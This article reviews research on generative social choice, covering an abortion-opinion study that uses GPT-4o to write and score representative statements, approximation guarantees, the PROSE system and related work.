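The team again recruited US residents through Prolific, but balanced the samples by gender and by vote in the 2020 presidential election (Biden, Trump, a third-party candidate or no vote). They excluded anyone under 22 so that every participant had been old enough to vote in 2020. The samples matched the population well on both measures but skewed young, with too many people aged 25 to 44.

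By 2024, some participants were having chatbots write their answers. The researchers recruited 110 people for each survey and read the responses. They removed four people from the generation sample and five from the validation sample for using a language model, and two from each for extremely careless answers. One answer included the message "You've hit the Free plan limit for GPT-4o". A team member who could not see the answers then cut each sample to 100 people to restore the political and gender balance.

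People in the generation sample wrote about how often they think about abortion, whether it should be legal, where their beliefs come from and which cases they find unclear. They then summed up their position in three sentences and rated five example statements. The statements in the new slate were also three sentences long, so each set out a whole position, whereas each of the pilot's statements named one "most important rule".

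The new seven-level rating scale ran from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6). The researchers gave it more favorable levels than unfavorable ones by putting "well" in the middle.

### The rebuilt queries

GPT-4o predicted ratings in much the same way as GPT-4 had in the pilot. In a test on 500 hidden ratings, its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. Fish and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o ranked pairs of ratings in the right order when the true ratings differed. It did so for 86.7% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and most errors were between ratings only one step apart.

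When both ratings in a pair were for the same statement, the figure was still 83.3%. This number is more useful because in every round the process has to find the 20 people who like a given statement most. It also shows that GPT-4o was not just recognizing popular statements, which the 2023 test had not ruled out. However, the topic may have made the task easier, because someone who considers abortion murder will predictably reject a pro-choice statement, while two people who both value privacy are harder to tell apart.

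The researchers changed the generative query more. They found that GPT-4o was poor at picking out a group of people who could agree on a statement, but good at writing a statement for a group it was given. They therefore separated the two tasks:

1. GPT-4o condenses each person's written answers into short points. It doesn't see their ratings, so that the example statements cannot influence the new ones.
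2. The researchers draw 50 of these points at random, and GPT-4o rates how well each point fits each person, from 1 to 7. Every person is now described by 50 numbers.
3. A clustering method sorts the remaining people into groups of 20 with similar numbers. Each round also includes two groups of five and two groups of ten, each built around a randomly chosen person.
4. For each group, GPT-4o lists the shared views and the disagreements, then writes a first-person statement meant to please the least satisfied member.
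5. GPT-4o's predicted ratings decide which candidate wins, as in the 2023 ensemble.

The pilot used the same predictions to form the like-minded groups and to score the statements written for them. Grouping now uses the 50 features instead, which removes part of that circularity, but GPT-4o still both writes and scores the candidate statements.

To test the writing step, the researchers drew 1,000 random groups of four people and compared GPT-4o's statements with those the members had written. They judged each statement by the lowest rating GPT-4o predicted for it within the group. A single GPT-4o statement beat all four human ones 61.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if all five were equally good. The best of four GPT-4o statements won 79.0% of the time, but some of that increase comes from having more attempts, since four statements would win 50% of the time if all eight were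 equally good.

The team also tested whether several attempts from the same source are worthwhile, a question from 2023. In each of 50 trials, they drew 80 people at random and had GPT-4o write statements for up to four nearest-neighbor groups of ten. About half the time, the statement from a single attempt had a 20th-highest predicted rating near the maximum. Taking the best of several attempts eliminated the occasional bad result. Repetition therefore helps even without a mix of sources, at least by GPT-4o's own scoring.

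### The process against a single prompt

For the comparison slate, GPT-4o received the full answers of all 100 people in one prompt and wrote five statements. The validation sample rated all ten statements in random order. The researchers then matched 20 people to each statement, separately for each slate.

| | Slate from the process | Slate from one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of assigned statement (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
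| People who chose "exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| People who chose "excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| People who chose a level below "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest dissenting coalition | 5 | 9 |

A dissenting coalition is a group of people who all rate one statement on the other slate at or above a certain level and their own assigned statements below it. A coalition would need 20 people to violate BJR, so neither slate came close to a violation. But BJR covers every possible statement, and this check tried only five against each slate.

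The process did better on every line, but the differences are small. It put 84 people in the top two levels, compared with 78 for the single prompt. Fish and colleagues give no confidence interval for this gap. A net gain of six could come from, for example, 12 people moving up into the top two levels and six moving down, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in four. The study also compared only one slate from each method. GPT-4o's output varies from run to run, so a second attempt with either method could have changed the gap.

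The wording of the single prompt matters too. It asked for "five different beliefs", each written so that as many people as possible would agree with it. It did not ask GPT-4o to give larger groups more statements. GPT-4o returned five distinct positions:

- legal, as a woman's right to choose;
- legal at all stages of pregnancy;
- legal up to the first or second trimester;
- illegal with exceptions;
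- illegal in all cases.

The process produced three nearly identical pro-choice statements, one statement that abortion should be illegal in most cases, and one that it is unacceptable as birth control but should be allowed in cases such as rape or danger to the mother's life.

The largest coalition against the single-prompt slate consisted of nine people who preferred one of the process's pro-choice statements. Some of the process's advantage may therefore come from giving the pro-choice majority three places. A single prompt could have asked for proportional representation, which would have made it a stronger baseline. It would also have required far less computation than the process, which needs about 2,300 predicted ratings for one slate, according to its description.

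The study addresses other doubts about the pilot more convincingly. Privacy statements are easy to endorse, but participants did not endorse every statement about abortion. The mean rating across all ten statements was only 2.74, and the people matched to the anti-abortion statement were very critical of the three pro-choice ones. The high ratings for assigned statements therefore reflect real differences of opinion. The best-of-five effect does not distort the comparison either, because both slates had five statements. But every group gave the three pro-choice statements similar ratings, so the division of 60 people among them is largely arbitrary.

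As in the pilot, the generation sample never rated the slate, so Fish and colleagues matched each person to their favorite example statement, counting anyone with tied favorites fractionally toward each. The two pro-choice examples were the favorites of 59.7 people, almost exactly the 60 whom three statements should represent. Another 8.3 people preferred a limit after the first trimester. The slate lacks this view, but the group is too small to be entitled to a statement.

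### Giving participants the last word

For high-stakes uses, Fish and colleagues recommend a "trust, but verify" policy based on the final vote by participants that they had proposed in September 2023. If a statement put forward by a participant shows that the slate violates BJR, the organizers could run the process again or choose a slate that satisfies BJR among the statements people had voted on. The result would then be no worse than that of a conventional process, even if the language model's output were badly corrupted.

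This is a good safeguard because it doesn't require anyone to understand how the model works. The team did not try it in 2024, although the generation sample had written 100 three-sentence statements that could have served as challengers. Rating that many statements would be a lot of work for each voter. In a large population most of the votes would be missing, the problem Halpern and colleagues had studied on Polis.

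### Guarantees when the answers are only roughly right

The original proof assumes perfect answers to both queries. Boehmer and colleagues (2025) replaced that assumption with limits on how wrong the answers can be. (They describe the original project as having used GPT-4o, and give the chatbot pilot as its result. That is a mistake: the November 2023 paper names GPT-4 and its base model, and OpenAI released GPT-4o only in 2024.)

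Their theorem uses four numbers:

- β is the largest error in any predicted rating.
- γ is the share of supporters that a generated statement keeps, compared with the best possible statement. At 0.8, it has at least 80% as many.
- δ is how many points lower those supporters may rate the generated statement.
- μ allows for GPT-4o's habit of writing less than the word limit permits. At 0.8, the generated statement only has to compete with statements up to 80% of the permitted length.

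With imperfect queries, the new process no longer rules out every BJR violation, only the more serious ones. The dissenting group must be at least

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\mu}$$

times the usual size, and its members must rate their assigned statements more than 2β + δ points below the threshold that the alternative statement meets. If β is 1, δ is 0 and γμ is 0.8, the process can still fail a group that is less than 25% larger than necessary, or one whose members fall short by two points or less.

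Prediction errors count double because the process may pass over a good statement whose ratings GPT-4o underestimates, then assign people to a worse one whose ratings it overestimates. Boehmer and colleagues also proved that no other process can guarantee a shortfall smaller than 2β + δ, so only better predictions can improve this part of the guarantee.

The theorem depends on the largest prediction error, so an average error of 0.93 does not establish a useful guarantee. According to the later manuscript on the pilot, GPT-4 predicted at least 3 for at least one rating that was actually 0 in the tests on example statements. That makes β at least 3 and the permitted shortfall at least 6 points on a scale that spans only 4, so the theorem would guarantee nothing for the 2023 pilot.

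Typical results should be better than the theorem's worst case. Boehmer and colleagues simulated 100 artificial problems in which they knew everyone's preferences. With perfect queries, the new process never violated their version of BJR. Violations occurred in 45 problems with modest errors (β and δ of 1, γ and μ of 0.85) and in all 100 with moderate errors (2 points, with γ and μ of 0.7), but they were much milder than the theorem allows.

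### PROSE and the limit on length

Boehmer and colleagues also replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on the total number of words, and each participant controls an equal share of that total. With 80 people and 160 words, each person controls two words, so a 20-word statement needs ten supporters.

The process starts by looking for statements that people would rate very highly. It tries different lengths and adds a statement when enough people support it for its length, then removes those people from consideration. When it finds no more statements, it lowers the required rating slightly and tries again. The number of statements therefore depends on how opinions are distributed, and nobody has to choose it beforehand.

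They built this into a system called PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), which uses GPT-4o for both queries. PROSE needs only some text from each person, whereas the earlier implementation needed a long survey with rated examples. They tested it on three sets of 80 online drug reviews, two about a birth control pill and one about a weight-loss drug. They also tested it on comments by 41 people in the Polis discussion about improving Bowling Green.

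The table shows how well each person's assigned statement captured their view, on a scale from 1 to 6. One set of birth control reviews has equal numbers at every rating from 1 to 10, and the other has mostly extreme ratings.

| Method | Birth control, equal | Birth control, extreme | Weight loss | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 | 3.87 | 3.39 | 3.54 |
| PROSE with five statements of any length | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 2.76 |
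| Clustering, then one statement per cluster | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| One prompt with everyone's text | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| One prompt with only the topic | 2.58 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.54 |

PROSE has the highest mean in every column. Two of its leads on the weight-loss reviews are not statistically significant at the 5% level, with p-values of 0.22 against the five-statement version and 0.053 against the prompt that named only the topic.

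However, GPT-4o rather than people rated these statements, using a different prompt from the one inside PROSE. This may explain why PROSE's lead over a single prompt with everyone's text, 0.48 to 0.77 points, is so much larger than the 0.16-point lead that human raters gave the process in the abortion study. Differences in topic, length limit and scale may also contribute. One result in the table suggests caution about the scores, because GPT-4o's slate for the weight-loss reviews scored higher when generated without the reviews (3.15) than with them (2.75).

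The comparison disadvantaged PROSE in one respect. The single-prompt slates were evaluated with the best possible matching of people to statements under GPT-4o's scores, while PROSE kept the matching from its run. Rematching would typically have raised PROSE's average by about 15%.

The fairness test, by contrast, favored PROSE. Boehmer and colleagues sampled 100 challenger statements for each dataset and counted how many revealed a violation. The share was 5% to 19% for PROSE and 13% to 65% for the single prompt with everyone's text. All the challengers came from PROSE's own run, so they had already been available for its slate.

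To check GPT-4o's scores against real behavior, the researchers used votes from the full Bowling Green discussion. For each of 51 people, they took five comments the person had voted for and five the person had voted against. Both the PROSE prompt and the scoring prompt gave the supported comments a higher average score for 84% of people. This is useful evidence from outside a survey, but the test is easy because it averages over five comments and a model could do well by recognizing comments that most people like.

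Boehmer and colleagues considered the two prompts fairly independent because the gaps measured with each prompt between liked and disliked comments were only weakly correlated in size (0.13). But both prompts were wrong about the same four people, whereas independent errors would produce about one such case. A systematic error shared by both prompts would raise PROSE's scores without making anyone better represented.

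### Other approaches and OpenAI's plans

Some later projects have language models stand in for people more extensively. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), model agents represent lawmakers, and another model mediates by proposing compromise statements. The agents evaluate the proposals over five rounds, and the mediator uses their feedback to write new ones. Generative social choice has no such feedback step, so its statements cannot be revised to address objections. But when the objections come from model agents, the result again depends on how well a model predicts what a person would think.

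*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) concerns a different kind of prediction, reconstructing how people vote from their sociodemographic profiles. GPT-4o's accuracy figures from the abortion study do not apply to that task, because in that study the model had read each person's own account of their views.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) builds fairness into the choice of each token and presents this as easier to verify. It objects to leaving fairness to general prompt instructions or checks on finished text. Building fairness into token choice makes the writing step more transparent, but the method still needs to know what each person would prefer. It also produces a single consensus statement, which cannot show how opinion is divided.

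*Habermolt* (2026) compares ten ways of producing a single statement, including single prompts, and describes a trade-off between how representative the statement is and how easy it is to act on.

Fish and colleagues accept that reliable models alone would not make such a process democratic. They argue that its designers should also state which fairness conditions it meets, as they would for any other voting rule. Boehmer and colleagues are more cautious, saying their work should at most inform political decisions and never automate them.

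OpenAI's grant helped fund both the pilot and the abortion study, and the company provided free access to its models for the work on PROSE. In its January 2024 report on the grant program, OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team that would build a system for collecting public input on how its models should behave and incorporating that input into the models. The announcement did not commit OpenAI to the pilot's five statements on personalization.
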